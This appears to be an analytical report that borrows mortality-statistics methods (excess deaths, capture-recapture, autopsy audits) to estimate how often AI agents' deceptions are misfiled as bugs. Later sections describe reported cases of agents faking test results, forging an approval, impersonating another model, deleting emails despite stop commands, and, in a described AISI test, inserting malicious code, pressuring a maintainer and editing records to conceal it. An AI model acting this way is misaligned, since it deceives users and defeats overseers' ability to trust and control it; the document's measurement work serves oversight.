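HIV officially accounted for 2.0% to 2.5% of deaths from 1996 to 2006. Birnbaum and colleagues estimated that the true share rose from 19% to 48% over that period, and that certifiers and coders had put more than 90% of HIV deaths under other causes. The ranges around those shares are wide (7% to 28% for 1996, and 38% to 50% for 2006) and depend on choices such as which countries supply the standard. But if HIV already caused anywhere near 19% of deaths in 1996, the supposedly clean baseline in the earlier study by Groenewald and colleagues included many hidden HIV deaths, which they counted as normal.

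The two studies also give different estimates of the share of HIV deaths that were hidden, 61% and more than 90%. They started from different recorded figures, and euphemisms may explain part of the gap. Some doctors wrote "retroviral disease" or "immune suppression" on death certificates, and *HIV/AIDS mortality trends pre and post ART for 1997-2012 in South Africa* (Pillay-van Wyk, Msemburi and colleagues, 2019) added such deaths to the HIV total. A study that counts these deaths as certified HIV deaths will find fewer hidden ones.

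To better distinguish HIV from other explanations, Pillay-van Wyk and colleagues also checked which causes had excess deaths that followed the share of pregnant women with HIV at antenatal clinics, after allowing for the delay between infection and death. They estimated 3.19 million HIV deaths from 1997 to 2012, but death certificates had named HIV in only 7% of them. They also estimated that 69% of deaths recorded as tuberculosis were due to HIV. Annual HIV deaths then fell from 283,564 in 2006 to 153,661 in 2012 as HIV treatment spread, which would be surprising if the extra deaths had been ordinary tuberculosis.

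People who looked at individual deaths found the same problem, though not always on the same scale. Audits of South African records from 2003–2004, cited by Birnbaum and colleagues, found that 53% to 73% of HIV deaths did not have HIV recorded as the underlying cause. *Validation of AIDS-related mortality in Botswana* reports a review of hospital charts in which doctors judged that 485 of 1,568 sampled deaths coded as unrelated to HIV were in fact related. They disagreed with only 12 of the 259 coded as HIV, so nearly all the errors were missed HIV deaths. *Using verbal autopsy to track epidemic dynamics* relies on interviews with relatives about the final illness, called verbal autopsies, instead of death certificates. From these interviews, doctors found that HIV deaths in the South African district of Agincourt had risen from none in 1992 to 2.5 per 1,000 people per year in 2005.

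Better registration, the obvious rival explanation, seems to account for little of the rise in recorded deaths. Recorded deaths rose by over 90% in a decade, but registration of adult deaths improved only from about 85% in 1996 to 89% in 2000, enough to raise the count by roughly 5%. Health-e News' *AIDS and mortality in South Africa* reports that the median age at death also fell, from 51 in 1997 to 44 in 2007, which more complete registration would not normally cause.

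### Deaths above the expected number

Groenewald and colleagues noted that, with complete registration, a severe epidemic would change the number and ages of all deaths whatever doctors wrote on the certificates. Excess mortality is a method that uses the total alone:

excess deaths = observed deaths − expected deaths

The expected number is a forecast based on earlier years. If the forecast for a country is 100 deaths and 140 people die, the excess is 40, or 40% of the expected number.

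COVID-19 had its own emergency code, but the code was of little use to doctors who had no test. *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues, 2022) forecast deaths in 2020 and 2021 from historical data, mostly for 2015–2019. It estimated 14.83 million excess deaths worldwide (95% interval 13.23 to 16.58 million), which was 2.74 times the 5.42 million COVID-19 deaths that countries had reported.

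The difference of about 9.4 million combines misfiled COVID-19 deaths with the deaths of people who died because hospitals were full, and of some who died in unrelated wars and disasters. It is also a net figure, because mild flu seasons and other changes prevented some deaths. Msemburi and colleagues still have reason to think the virus killed most of these people in many countries, because places that largely kept it out, such as Australia and New Zealand, had little excess. The causes of the gap can also change over time. WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026) puts the excess for 2020–2023 at 22.1 million, against 7.0 million reported deaths. WHO attributes much of the early gap to indirect deaths and most of the later gap to under-reporting as testing declined.

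The forecast of expected deaths can make an excess-death estimate wrong even where the count of deaths is excellent. The WHO first estimated 195,000 excess deaths for Germany. Msemburi and colleagues found that an adjustment to the older data had created a false dip in 2019, and that their flexible trend line had followed it down, making the expected number too low. A straight line fitted to the unadjusted data gave an excess of 122,000 from the same count of deaths.

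Many other countries lacked a good count. Only 100 had monthly national figures, so researchers used models to estimate the rest. According to *Impact of COVID-19 on mortality in coastal Kenya*, global estimates of excess deaths for the same two years range from 14.8 to 19.8 million, largely because of uncertainty about Africa.

### What could take the place of age

Age works well for finding HIV deaths recorded under other causes. A clerk can record it without any theory about the cause of death. Ordinary diseases have fairly stable age patterns, HIV has a different one, and HIV deaths are rare in at least one age group. A feature of AI incidents would need similar properties to help find deceptions recorded as bugs.

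Model generation is the easiest candidate to record. Early chatbots could be the equivalent of people aged 65 to 79, since they were poor at carrying a deception through several steps. But each generation also brings new users, new tasks and new software around the model, so almost any change in bugs would correlate with model generation.

Tool access and task length narrow the search. An agent that can run commands can fake a test result or delete a log, and a long task gives it more opportunities to hide an early mistake. But ordinary failures also become more likely with more tools and steps, so a rise in bugs on long tasks is not suspicious by itself, just as a rise in deaths is not suspicious by itself when the population is growing.

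Whether anyone was monitoring the agent is more informative. A software fault should occur equally often whether or not the model has reason to think somebody is watching. If false reports of finished work were concentrated in sessions that the model had reason to think were unwatched, they would be hard to attribute to a broken tool. But people will record more bugs of every kind in watched sessions, so an analyst would have to compare each kind's share of the reports in the two settings, not the number of reports. Public records seldom contain information about monitoring.

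The best candidate is probably whether the error made the model's work look better than it was. A testing tool with random faults should fail some good code as well as pass some bad code. If nearly all the errors involve passing bad code, random faults are a poor explanation.

Even here, most of the recorded errors of a perfectly honest agent would tend to favour its score. An agent that sees a false failure will usually try again, so the error may never reach a bug report. A false success ends the task, and the error remains until a customer finds it. An analyst would need to know how large this imbalance is before drawing any conclusion from the pattern.

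### A shift among the bugs

The following invented database is detailed enough to try the South African method on. Coders have gone back through two years of entries labelled "bug" and recorded the type of task and the direction of the error for each.

| Incidents labelled "bug" | Year 1 | Expected in year 2 | Observed in year 2 | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short task, no tools | 100 | 150 | 150 | 0 |
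| Short task, with tools | 60 | 90 | 93 | 3 |
| Long task with tools, error hurt the score | 20 | 30 | 32 | 2 |
| Long task with tools, error favoured the score | 20 | 30 | 75 | 45 |
| All | 200 | 300 | 350 | 50 |

The first row is the reference group, because a chatbot without tools has the least opportunity to deceive. Its bugs grew by half, so the expected numbers in the other rows are one and a half times those of year 1. A published total would show only that bugs had risen from 200 to 350, but the breakdown shows that 45 of the 50 unexpected bugs are in one row. The row above it serves as a control, because errors that hurt the score should also have multiplied if customers had merely started giving agents more long tasks.

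The excess of 45 does not establish that there were 45 deceptions, because a single testing tool that displayed "passed" whenever it crashed could produce the same row. Investigators can use the table to choose which 75 entries to read first, and more than half of those entries probably have some cause that was rarer the year before.

An excess this large is unlikely to be due to chance, which would typically shift an excess based on such counts by only about 10. With a tenth as many incidents, the last row would have 7 or 8 bugs where the analyst expected 3, and that difference could easily be luck. Real collections are closer to this smaller size. The registry of agent incidents by Kumar and colleagues has only 38 safety failures that involve generative AI and no adversary, and splitting them by year, task and direction would leave most cells almost empty.

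The excess can also be underestimated if the baseline already includes misfiled cases, as it did in 1996. If 10 of the 20 bugs in the last row of year 1 were already deceptions, the expected number of ordinary bugs in year 2 is 15, and the excess is 60 instead of 45. Birnbaum and colleagues dealt with this by using other countries as the standard. The closest equivalent for AI might be conventional automation software, which makes errors but cannot deceive. However, it may fail in such different ways that the comparison would be worthless.

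The signature is the hardest part to copy. Groenewald and colleagues knew what HIV deaths looked like because thousands of certificates named HIV, and surveys of infection had a matching age pattern. Confirmed deceptions by AI agents are few, and METR's catalogue is too selective to provide a profile. Using the direction of the error as a signature therefore relies on an argument about how deception should look, with little data from actual cases.

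### Why the number of tasks matters

WHO could forecast deaths from five years of history because populations change slowly. The use of AI does not. An excess calculation for AI incidents therefore has to begin with a rate:

expected incidents = earlier incidents per task × number of tasks now

Suppose agents gave 1,000 false reports of success in a million tasks last year and 2,600 this year. If they performed two million tasks this year, the expected number is 2,000 and the excess is 600. If they performed 2.6 million, there is no excess. An outsider who doesn't know the number of tasks can't tell which case is true.

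Mengesha and colleagues designed their monitoring framework to address this problem. An analyst first specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm, and over what period. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods and compares their growth. The trend is "mitigating" if exposure grows while harm per exposure falls, and "escalating" if both grow.

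In their self-driving example, the crash rate fell from over nine per million miles in 2024 to under six in 2025. Crashes reported to the US road-safety regulator rose from 537 to 1,021, but the cars' mileage rose faster, from roughly 57 million to 187 million. They found a similar pattern in the chatbot conversations about self-harm. The rate of harmful responses fell from 60% to about a third. The number of harmful responses rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, while the conversations in which they could occur rose from about 4 million to 12 million.

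The chatbot result is less secure. Mengesha and colleagues drew random values from a range around each estimate and gave "mitigating" a weight of 59%, "escalating" 10% and "unclassifiable" 32%. For self-driving cars, where the crash data are much better, "mitigating" had a weight of 91%.

The framework also allows an analyst to give no answer. Analysts use direct measurements if they can, then combinations of indirect ones, then expert estimates. They abstain if the experts can't agree or if the experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. Mengesha and colleagues left three of their own questions unclassified: AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms, wrongful arrests after face-recognition errors, and deepfake investment scams. Deliberate harms are especially difficult because attackers don't announce their attempts and nobody reports the ones that fail. A model that deceives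 people would present much the same difficulty.

Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that the framework won't identify emerging mechanisms of harm, since someone has to define a harmful event before anyone can count it. The South African approach can help identify which events to define. For example, researchers might ask how many of the long coding tasks that agents carried out unsupervised each year ended with a false report of success. A reviewer can answer that without deciding what the model intended.

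The public should abstain from answering that question for now, because neither number is available. A developer could do much better. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts when looking for break-ins, so it could also count its agents' tasks and check a sample of their final reports.

### Other reasons for a shift

If a real database showed a pattern like the one in the invented table, the first explanation to rule out would be wider use of agents. Dividing the number of incidents by the number of tasks tests this directly if the tasks are similar in length and use similar tools. When the number of tasks is secret, the number of errors that hurt the score is a rough substitute, because heavier use should increase both kinds of error.

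Even that substitute could become distorted as models improve. If a new model makes fewer of the obvious errors that lower its score, false successes will make up a larger share of its bugs, even though the model is no less honest than before. Analysts should therefore check whether false successes per task have risen too. The same caution applies to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's tracker, where the share of incidents labelled intentional and the share attributed to people have both risen every year since 2021.

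New logging can make a failure seem to be increasing when it isn't. Kenya's national registration now covers more than half of deaths, but coverage has grown so quickly that *Impact of COVID-19 on mortality in coastal Kenya* treats the figures as unsuitable for measuring trends. It instead uses a surveillance site that follows the same local population over many years. Similarly, a developer could keep the logging unchanged for a fixed set of customers or internal projects. It could also run its new detection software on old transcripts. If the false reports were there all along, the logging explains the rise. A jump on the day the logging changed, with no new model released, would also suggest that the logging was responsible.

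Press attention probably increases the number of recorded cases, whereas stigma kept HIV off South African death certificates. A rise in reports of scheming on X, for example, might come from more people looking for it. Attention tends to bring in old events along with new ones, as happened when Atherton went back through the Kosovo press. Sorting incidents by the date they happened, instead of the date someone reported them, would reveal some of this effect. Company logs are a better check, because journalists don't influence how many false reports they contain.

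The most convincing test would follow Pillay-van Wyk and colleagues in using a separate measure of the suspected cause. If a developer's own tests found that one version of a model hid its mistakes twice as often as another, the excess of favourable bugs should be larger among customers using that version for the same kind of work. If the developer then trained the model to stop hiding mistakes, those bugs should become rarer while ordinary bugs stayed as common as before. A faulty testing tool would produce neither pattern, because it would affect both versions alike and retraining the model would not repair it.

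## Comparing independent lists of the same events

An excess of deaths or bugs shows that something has changed, but not which records are wrong. If someone else has listed the same events from different sources, researchers can look up each event in the official record and see how officials filed it.

### Deaths at the hands of the police

Since 1949, American death statistics have had a category for people killed by the police. It is now called "legal intervention" and applies whether or not the force was lawful, but certifiers and coders fail to use it for most of the deaths it should cover. *Fatal police violence by race and state in the USA, 1980–2019* (2021), a study in The Lancet, estimated that police killed 30,800 people between 1980 and 2018, and that 17,100 of these deaths (55.5%) were missing from the category.

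The Lancet study compared official death rates for each state, year and racial or ethnic group with rates from three databases built from news reports and public records. It did not compare individual deaths. It treated one of the databases, the Guardian's The Counted, as the standard. The Counted covers only 2015 and 2016, and the study used data from the other two only from 2005 onward. The estimate for earlier decades therefore assumes that certifiers missed police killings at much the same rate as they did later, apart from an adjustment for the share involving firearms.

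Rates cannot show how the missing deaths were recorded, so Feldman, Gruskin and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics*, looked up individual people. They started with the 1,146 deaths that The Counted listed for 2015 and removed 60 that did not fit the official definition, such as most deaths of people struck accidentally by police cars. They sent the other 1,086 names to the National Death Index, a federal service that finds death records for researchers, and checked that dates and states matched. They found records for 991 of these people.

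| Official cause of death | Deaths | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Legal intervention | 444 | 44.8% |
| Assault | 471 | 47.5% |
| Undetermined or missing | 22 | 2.2% |
| Suicide | 16 | 1.6% |
| Accident | 15 | 1.5% |
| Circulatory or respiratory disease | 14 | 1.4% |
| Mental disorder or other cause | 9 | 0.9% |

This is a clear case of misfiling, because the deaths were on record but most were filed under the same wrong category. Redistribution would not have helped, because "assault" is not a garbage code.

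The usual reason is that the certifier did not mention the police. The certificate has a space for how the injury occurred but no instruction to mention the police, and a coder who reads only "shot by another person" will choose assault. Some certifiers also have a motive to leave the police out. According to the Lancet study, many medical examiners and coroners work for or within police departments. In a 2011 survey of medical examiners, 22% of respondents said an elected official or appointee had pressed them to change a cause or manner of death. Neither fact shows how many of the omissions were deliberate.

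Unusual deaths were the most likely to be misfiled. Certifiers and coders misfiled 53% of the deaths involving firearms but 86% of the others. The 46 deaths that followed the use of a Taser were spread across assault, accident, heart and lung disease, mental disorders and undetermined causes, with only 6 coded as legal intervention. The misfiled share also varied by state. Among states with at least ten matched deaths, it ranged from 18% in Washington to 100% in Oklahoma, although both use the same codes.

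The MIT scheme for AI incidents also has a subdomain for an AI that pursues its own goals. The police deaths suggest that coders may not use such a category even when it fits. As with those deaths, researchers can check by first finding the cases in another source and then looking up their labels.

### Estimating the events on neither list

A second list also helps with non-recording. Ecologists who want to know how many fish are in a lake catch some, mark them, release them and later catch another batch. If a fifth of the second batch carries marks, the first batch was probably about a fifth of the lake's fish. Capture-recapture applies the same reasoning to lists. The simplest version, the Lincoln-Petersen formula, is

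N = (A × B) / m

where A and B are the numbers of events on the two lists, m is the number on both, and N is the estimated total. The formula tends to come out too high when the overlap is small, and it gives no answer when there is no overlap. Chapman's version corrects for this:

N = (A + 1) × (B + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

In an invented example, one database lists 60 cases in which an AI agent deceived its user, another lists 45, and 9 cases are on both. Together they contain 96 different cases. The second database includes 9 of the first one's 60 cases, or 15%. If it also includes 15% of all cases, the total is 45 / 0.15 = 300. Chapman's formula gives about 280, so roughly two-thirds of the cases are on neither list.

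With only 9 cases in common, that estimate is very uncertain. The standard formula for its variance is

(A + 1) × (B + 1) × (A − m) × (B − m) / [(m + 1)² × (m + 2)]

which gives a standard error of about 68 and a 95% interval from about 146 to 414.

Feldman and colleagues had a much larger overlap. They put 599 deaths only on The Counted's list, 36 only in the official category and 487 in both, assuming that the 95 people they could not find had the same mix of codes as the rest. The Lincoln-Petersen formula gives 1,086 × 523 / 487, or about 1,166 deaths, including 44 on neither list. By that estimate, The Counted included 93% of the deaths and the official category 45%.

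Such estimates depend on several assumptions:

- Both lists cover the same kind of event, in the same place and period.
- Every entry is a real case.
- Researchers can tell which entries refer to the same event.
- Being on one list does not change an event's chance of being on the other.
- All events are equally easy to catch, or at least one list catches them evenly.

According to a review cited in *Counting the Uncounted* (Rafe and Das, 2026), the last two fail most often. The paper gives examples of uneven catching from road safety. In Hong Kong, police recorded nearly 60% of crashes that required hospital care, but only about a third of those involving children or cyclists. AI databases are probably just as uneven. Mengesha and colleagues judge that a sudden, dramatic harm to an English-speaking consumer is far more likely to reach a database than a slow or diffuse one.

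The easiest assumption to overlook is that researchers have matched the records correctly. In the invented example, if they miss 3 of the 9 matches because the two databases describe the events differently, Chapman's estimate rises from 280 to 400. If they wrongly match 3 extra pairs, it falls to about 215. AI incidents are harder to match than deaths because a death certificate has a name and a date, while an incident record may contain only a description such as "a coding agent deleted some files".

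### Lists that share a source

Now suppose that 300 deceptions took place and newspapers covered 100 of them. Both databases draw their cases only from those 100, and they do so independently. One contains 60 and the other 45, so they should have about 27 in common. The estimate is then 60 × 45 / 27 = 100, which is the number of deceptions that newspapers covered. It leaves out the other 200, which neither database could have found.

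The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, two of the best-known AI databases, come close to this arrangement. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) describes both as drawing primarily on news and trade media. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) warns that dependence on media coverage makes incident databases miss unreported incidents and over-represent large, English-speaking companies. The MIT tracker would be useless as a second list because it takes every incident from the AI Incident Database. Comparing the two media-based collections could still reveal inconsistent labels. However, *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that they differ in scope and in the fields they record, so matching them would take work.

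Lists can also overlap too little. Suppose there are 200 deceptions by coding agents and 100 by consumer chatbots. A list compiled by programmers includes 50 of the coding-agent cases and 10 of the chatbot cases, while a list compiled from newspapers includes 5 coding-agent cases and 40 chatbot cases. The lists should share about five cases, and the formula then gives more than 500 deceptions instead of 300. A small overlap may therefore mean that many cases are missing, or only that the two lists cover different kinds of cases.

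In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) tested how shared failures affect estimates when the true total is known. Theodoro replayed recorded sessions of AI agents while a separate ledger counted every action. Partway through each run, Theodoro shut down both relays that carried the agents' logs, so the two logs lost many of the same actions. Across 277 usable runs, each with 316 to 353 actions, the estimate from applying Chapman's formula to the two logs was on average 54 actions too low. Its 95% interval contained the true number in only 10 runs.

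The intervals were typically less than four actions wide, so the output gave no sign of the problem. When Theodoro compared the logs with a record of what the agents had left behind at the end, which did not pass through the relays, the typical error fell to about 4 actions. The interval, which Theodoro had also widened to allow for losses in blocks, contained the true number in 269 of the 277 runs. Adding a source that failed for different reasons helped far more than a better formula for the first two logs could have.

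If researchers cannot find such a source, they can test how much dependence would matter. Feldman and colleagues worried that journalists and coroners both rely on what the police tell them, so they recalculated their total using the strongest dependence between two lists that an earlier study had reported, which came from killings in Syria. This multiplied the number of deaths on neither list by about 2.5, but the total rose only from 1,166 to 1,233 because The Counted had already found nearly all the deaths. The same adjustment to the invented AI example would raise the Lincoln-Petersen total from 300 to about 610.

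### Deaths in the Central Mediterranean

A newer study, *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (Zens and Sigman, 2026), deals with both dependence between lists and differences in how likely events are to be recorded. It uses records from the Missing Migrants Project, a database run by the UN's International Organization for Migration. The database lists 1,562 fatal incidents on the route from 2014 to 2025, in which 25,712 people died or went missing. Each entry names its sources, which Zens and Sigman sorted into four groups and treated as four lists. UN and other international bodies reported 72% of the recorded incidents, the media 30%, charities and other non-governmental groups 17%, and governments 11%.

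These lists are not independent, since a newspaper may repeat a coastguard's press release. Zens and Sigman therefore used a model that assumes several hidden classes of incident, each with its own reporting pattern and typical death toll. One class might contain large shipwrecks that everyone reports, and another might contain small-boat incidents that hardly anyone notices. The model estimates the classes from the data and lets the reporting patterns change over time.

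The estimated true number of incidents is between 2,170 and 2,952, and the estimated number of deaths is between 31,922 and 41,413 (95% intervals). The database therefore contains 53% to 72% of the incidents and 62% to 81% of the deaths. The share is higher for deaths because small incidents are the most likely to go unreported.

AI incident databases would also benefit from counting incidents separately from people harmed. The finding that small incidents are missed more often probably applies to AI too, since a lie that wastes one programmer's afternoon is easier to overlook than a deleted company database.

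The study also has a weakness, because one team compiled all four lists. Once the team had learned of a shipwreck from the UN, it may not have noted that a newspaper had reported it too. Such omissions make the overlap look too small and could push the estimate up. Anyone who sorted the AI Incident Database's sources into press, company and user reports would face the same problem, because its editors don't need to find every source once they have a good one.

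### 698 incidents from X

The nearest equivalent to The Counted for AI deception is *Scheming in the wild*, a 2026 paper from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs considered newspapers a poor source because journalists rarely cover technical incidents in which nobody is badly hurt, so they searched X (formerly Twitter) for posts in which people shared evidence of AI systems misbehaving.

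The search covered posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, included a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and contained either an image or a link to a shared chat. It returned 3,391,950 posts. A cheap language model, instructed to keep borderline posts, discarded the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 read these, including the text in their screenshots, and scored each from 0 to 9.

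| Score | Meaning | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Irrelevant, clearly an ordinary error or misuse, or a claim without evidence | Not counted |
| 3–4 | Some evidence, but an innocent explanation remains plausible | Not counted |
| 5 | Clear evidence, and scheming-related behaviour is the likelier explanation, but the case is minor, partial or of doubtful credibility | 516 |
| 6 | Strong evidence of behaviour that is limited in scope | 152 |
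| 7 | Strong, verifiable evidence that would concern a sceptical expert | 29 |
| 8 | More severe or more clearly strategic | 1 |
| 9 | Unambiguous evidence of serious, covert and strategic behaviour | 0 |

The instructions were cautious. The model had to choose the lower of two scores when unsure, and to treat doubtful cases as "mundane error". It had to give no points to posts without a transcript, and to exclude or heavily mark down jokes, advertising, and behaviour that users had provoked with trick prompts. In all, 895 posts scored 5 or more. The researchers merged those about the same event, which left 698 incidents. Of the posts, 112 were about a single event, in which an agent deleted hundreds of a user's emails while ignoring commands to stop.

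Shaffer Shane and colleagues call the 698 cases "scheming-related", which means that the AI acted against someone's intentions or concealed something, but not necessarily both. Not all of them are scheming, even leaving aside the dispute over what that word should cover. The agent that deleted the emails, for example, concealed nothing. Other cases are much closer to deception. One agent failed to start Claude Opus as its user had asked, then pretended to be Opus for seven hours. A Claude coding agent wrote itself a message approving a deployment and later claimed that the user had sent it.

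Some of the incidents look like ordinary errors despite the rule about doubtful cases. In one, Google's Antigravity coding tool deleted a user's entire drive after the user asked it to clear a cache. The study itself describes the tool as misinterpreting the instruction. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that limited ability may explain many of the most harmful incidents better than any hidden aim. Only 30 incidents scored 7 or more, so a stricter threshold would greatly reduce the total.

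To check the scoring, two human experts rated 52 posts. Their agreement with each other, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.70. On this scale, 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and large disagreements lower the score more than small ones. Opus 4.6 scored 0.77 against the experts' consensus, the highest of nine models.

That is respectable, but the experts worked on a hand-picked set that included examples of every behaviour of interest. In the real collection, only about one screened post in 200 scored 5 or more. If the model wrongly gave a 5 to one irrelevant post in 400, it would produce around 460 false reports, half of the 895. A test on 52 posts could not detect an error rate that low. The model may equally have rejected real cases, since it was instructed to. Finding out which error was larger would require a random sample of high-scoring and low-scoring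 posts.

### The 4.9-fold rise

The researchers counted 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Screened posts rose only 1.7-fold, and posts that combined AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold. More talk about AI therefore doesn't fully explain the increase. In a statistical model of the daily counts, incidents grew by about 47% a month, or roughly 27% after adjusting for the volume of discussion.

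Heavier use could account for the rise, even if AI systems became no more inclined to scheme. Several new agents and coding models came out during those months, and more people gave them access to their files and email, but the study has no count of the agents' tasks. Users may also have become better at capturing evidence, which would move posts from a score of 4 to a 5 without any change in the agents. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge these possibilities.

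OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the Loss of Control Observatory, which has the same government funder, counted more than 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly double June's number. Either the monthly number fell well below 319 in the spring and then rose again, or the counting method changed and the two counts are not comparable.

More months of data would not remove the evidence's other weaknesses. X has many programmers and AI enthusiasts, so it probably over-represents coding agents and under-represents chatbots used in schools or hospitals. People can also fake a screenshot or crop out the instruction that explains the agent's behaviour. Links to shared chats are harder to fake, but they don't cover agents working outside a chat window. The researchers looked into the background of some cases but did not verify all 698. They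 believe the true number of incidents is higher, because many users never post about them and many companies forbid it. That is likely, but some of the 698 may still not be genuine.

### What "a small fraction" can mean

Shaffer Shane and colleagues also report that the AI Incident Database captured "only a small fraction" of the incidents they found. They give no number, and they do not explain how they searched the database or what they counted as a match. Without the size of the overlap, nobody can apply a capture-recapture formula to the two lists. Readers also cannot tell whether the other incidents were absent from the database or recorded under another name.

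From February to July 2026, the database's editors added 257 incidents of every kind, and Atherton's round-ups put only 23 of them under agents and cybersecurity. The study found 319 incidents in the 32 days to 12 March alone. Even if all 257 additions had been among these, 62 would have been missing, and most of the additions were clearly something else, such as scams and deepfakes. Editors may add more of the incidents later, and one entry can cover several similar cases. Still, most of the 319 were probably never in the database, so misfiling could account for only a small part of the gap.

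That differs greatly from the police deaths, where Feldman and colleagues found 91% of the people in the official records. The difference isn't necessarily a failure by the database, which requires an alleged harm or near harm. Most of the harms in the study were minor or easy to reverse, and some incidents may have caused none. A fair comparison would first remove the incidents that the database's rules exclude, as Feldman and colleagues removed 60 deaths from The Counted.

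Misfiling could still be common among the few incidents that are in both lists. Two of these are easy to identify. One is the study's highest-scoring incident, which is evidently the coding agent's blog post attacking a volunteer maintainer. Atherton put it among agentic and workflow failures. That label leaves out the attack, but "deception" would not obviously be better, because the agent made the attack in public.

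The other is the Replit deletion, which happened in July 2025, three months before the study's period began. The study still counts an October post about it as an incident, and a December post seems to describe the same deletion. When the researchers reviewed five Replit posts that their program had merged, they split them into five incidents, although two posts concerned this deletion and two concerned another one. These errors barely change the total, but they show how easily careful people can miscount events that have no identifying number.

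### A matching study

A random sample of perhaps 100 of the 698 incidents could settle the question. A researcher would record each incident's date, the product, what the AI did and what damage followed. Two people would then search the full text of the database for each incident, without looking at the labels, and compare their matches. They would need matching rules fixed in advance, such as how many days apart two reports of one event may be. They would also need the editors' help to search submissions that never became entries.

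| What the search finds | What it means |
|---|---|
| No entry and no submission | Non-recording, because nobody told the database |
| A submission that the editors refused or classed as an "issue" | Non-recording, because of the database's scope |
| An entry that classifies the behaviour as the study does | Correct filing, if the study is right |
| An entry with a different label | Possible misfiling, or an error in the study |
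| A mention inside an entry about many cases | Recorded, but not countable as a separate incident |

The situation in the last row is a real possibility. The OECD's monitor has a single entry, *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), that covers all of the study's nearly 700 cases. A poorly written program could count this as one match or as hundreds.

Suppose that 92 of the 100 incidents have no entry, 2 have entries under an AI pursuing its own goals, and 6 have entries under lack of capability. Then at most 6% of the sample is misfiled, and better labels would do little to close the gap. But 6 of the 8 incidents in the database (75%) may have the wrong label, which would matter a great deal to anyone using its categories. Reporting both percentages is more useful than giving a single figure for "missing" incidents, which would combine those that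 were never recorded with those that may be misfiled.

Even with careful matching, the two lists would not be suitable for estimating a total. Journalists find stories on X, which increases the overlap, while differences in what the lists cover reduce it, and nobody knows which effect is larger. A list from inside the companies would depend less on public attention, and METR's small catalogue could be a start.

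A developer could run a more direct version of the police study. It would collect public complaints that its agent had lied or hidden something, ask the users for permission to find the original sessions, and check each complaint against the full log, which would expose faked and cropped screenshots. The developer could then check whether its staff had opened a ticket for the same session and what they had called it. A complaint with no ticket would count as non-recording. A confirmed deception with a ticket marked "bug" would be misfiled in the same way as a police shooting coded as assault.

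## What evidence can show that a model deceived

A developer who compares a ticket marked "bug" with the full log still has to decide what the log proves. Any audit has to check the routine label against a reference standard, the best available judgement of a case's true cause. Mortality researchers have spent decades working out what should count as a reference standard for deaths. The question is much newer for AI models, and one of the most thorough attempts to answer it followed a security incident in July 2026.

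### Checking a certificate against the body

Autopsy is the traditional reference standard for cause of death. In *Discrepancies between clinical and autopsy diagnosis and the value of post mortem histology*, Roulson, Benbow and Hasleton (2005) pooled earlier comparisons. They concluded that at least a third of death certificates were likely incorrect and that half of autopsies revealed something nobody had suspected while the patient was alive. For over 20% of these unexpected findings, pathologists could make the correct diagnosis only by examining tissue under a microscope.

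Figures like these can exaggerate the error rate among all deaths, because doctors tend to request an autopsy when a death puzzles them. Shojania, Burton and colleagues (2003) tried to correct for this in *Changes in Rates of Autopsy-Detected Diagnostic Errors Over Time*. They estimated that a US hospital that autopsied 5% of its dead would find a major missed diagnosis in 24.4% of autopsies, compared with 8.4% if it autopsied everyone. People who investigate AI incidents have the same problem, because they spend months on the incidents that made headlines and very little time on ordinary tickets.

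Full autopsies are also expensive, and many families refuse them. A cheaper method is to take small tissue samples with needles. *Validity of a Minimally Invasive Autopsy for Cause of Death Determination in Adults in Mozambique* (Castillo et al., 2016) compared the two methods on 112 bodies. The people analysing the needle samples knew neither the patient's history nor the autopsy result, and their diagnosis matched the autopsy's in 75.9% of cases.

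When there is no tissue to examine, researchers can grade the medical records. Murray, Lopez and colleagues (2011) did this to test verbal autopsies (interviews with relatives), using criteria they wrote in advance for each disease. The highest grade generally required firm evidence such as a laboratory test or a scan, while lower grades accepted signs that a doctor had seen and written down. The Child Health and Mortality Prevention Surveillance network, which investigates child deaths in Africa and South Asia, gives all the evidence to a panel of specialists, who agree on a chain of causes and record how certain they are.

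The closest parallel to AI deception in mortality statistics is probably suicide. An autopsy can establish that a man died of an overdose, but not whether he meant to. To decide that, a coroner needs letters, witnesses and knowledge of his circumstances, and sometimes must leave the question open. An investigator of an AI incident likewise has to establish what the system did and then, usually from weaker evidence, why it did it.

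### A hacking test that reached real people

A complete transcript of what the model wrote, together with a log of every action it took, is the closest equivalent to the body in a death investigation. If an agent reports that all tests passed and the log contains no test run, the report was false, whatever the reason. These records are better evidence than a body in one way, because they preserve the order of events. But someone has to read them, and agents can tamper with them, as METR found in the Hugging Face case.

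The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had such logs when one of its tests went wrong. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which an agent had to find protected data on a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access open and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. On 28 July, security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from.

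In the most serious run, Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project on the code-sharing site GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers, then created fake identities to pressure one of them into approving the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

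AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, took two of them in a single run, and Mythos 5 took the other 17. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), those 17 came from nine of the 43 runs involving Mythos 5.

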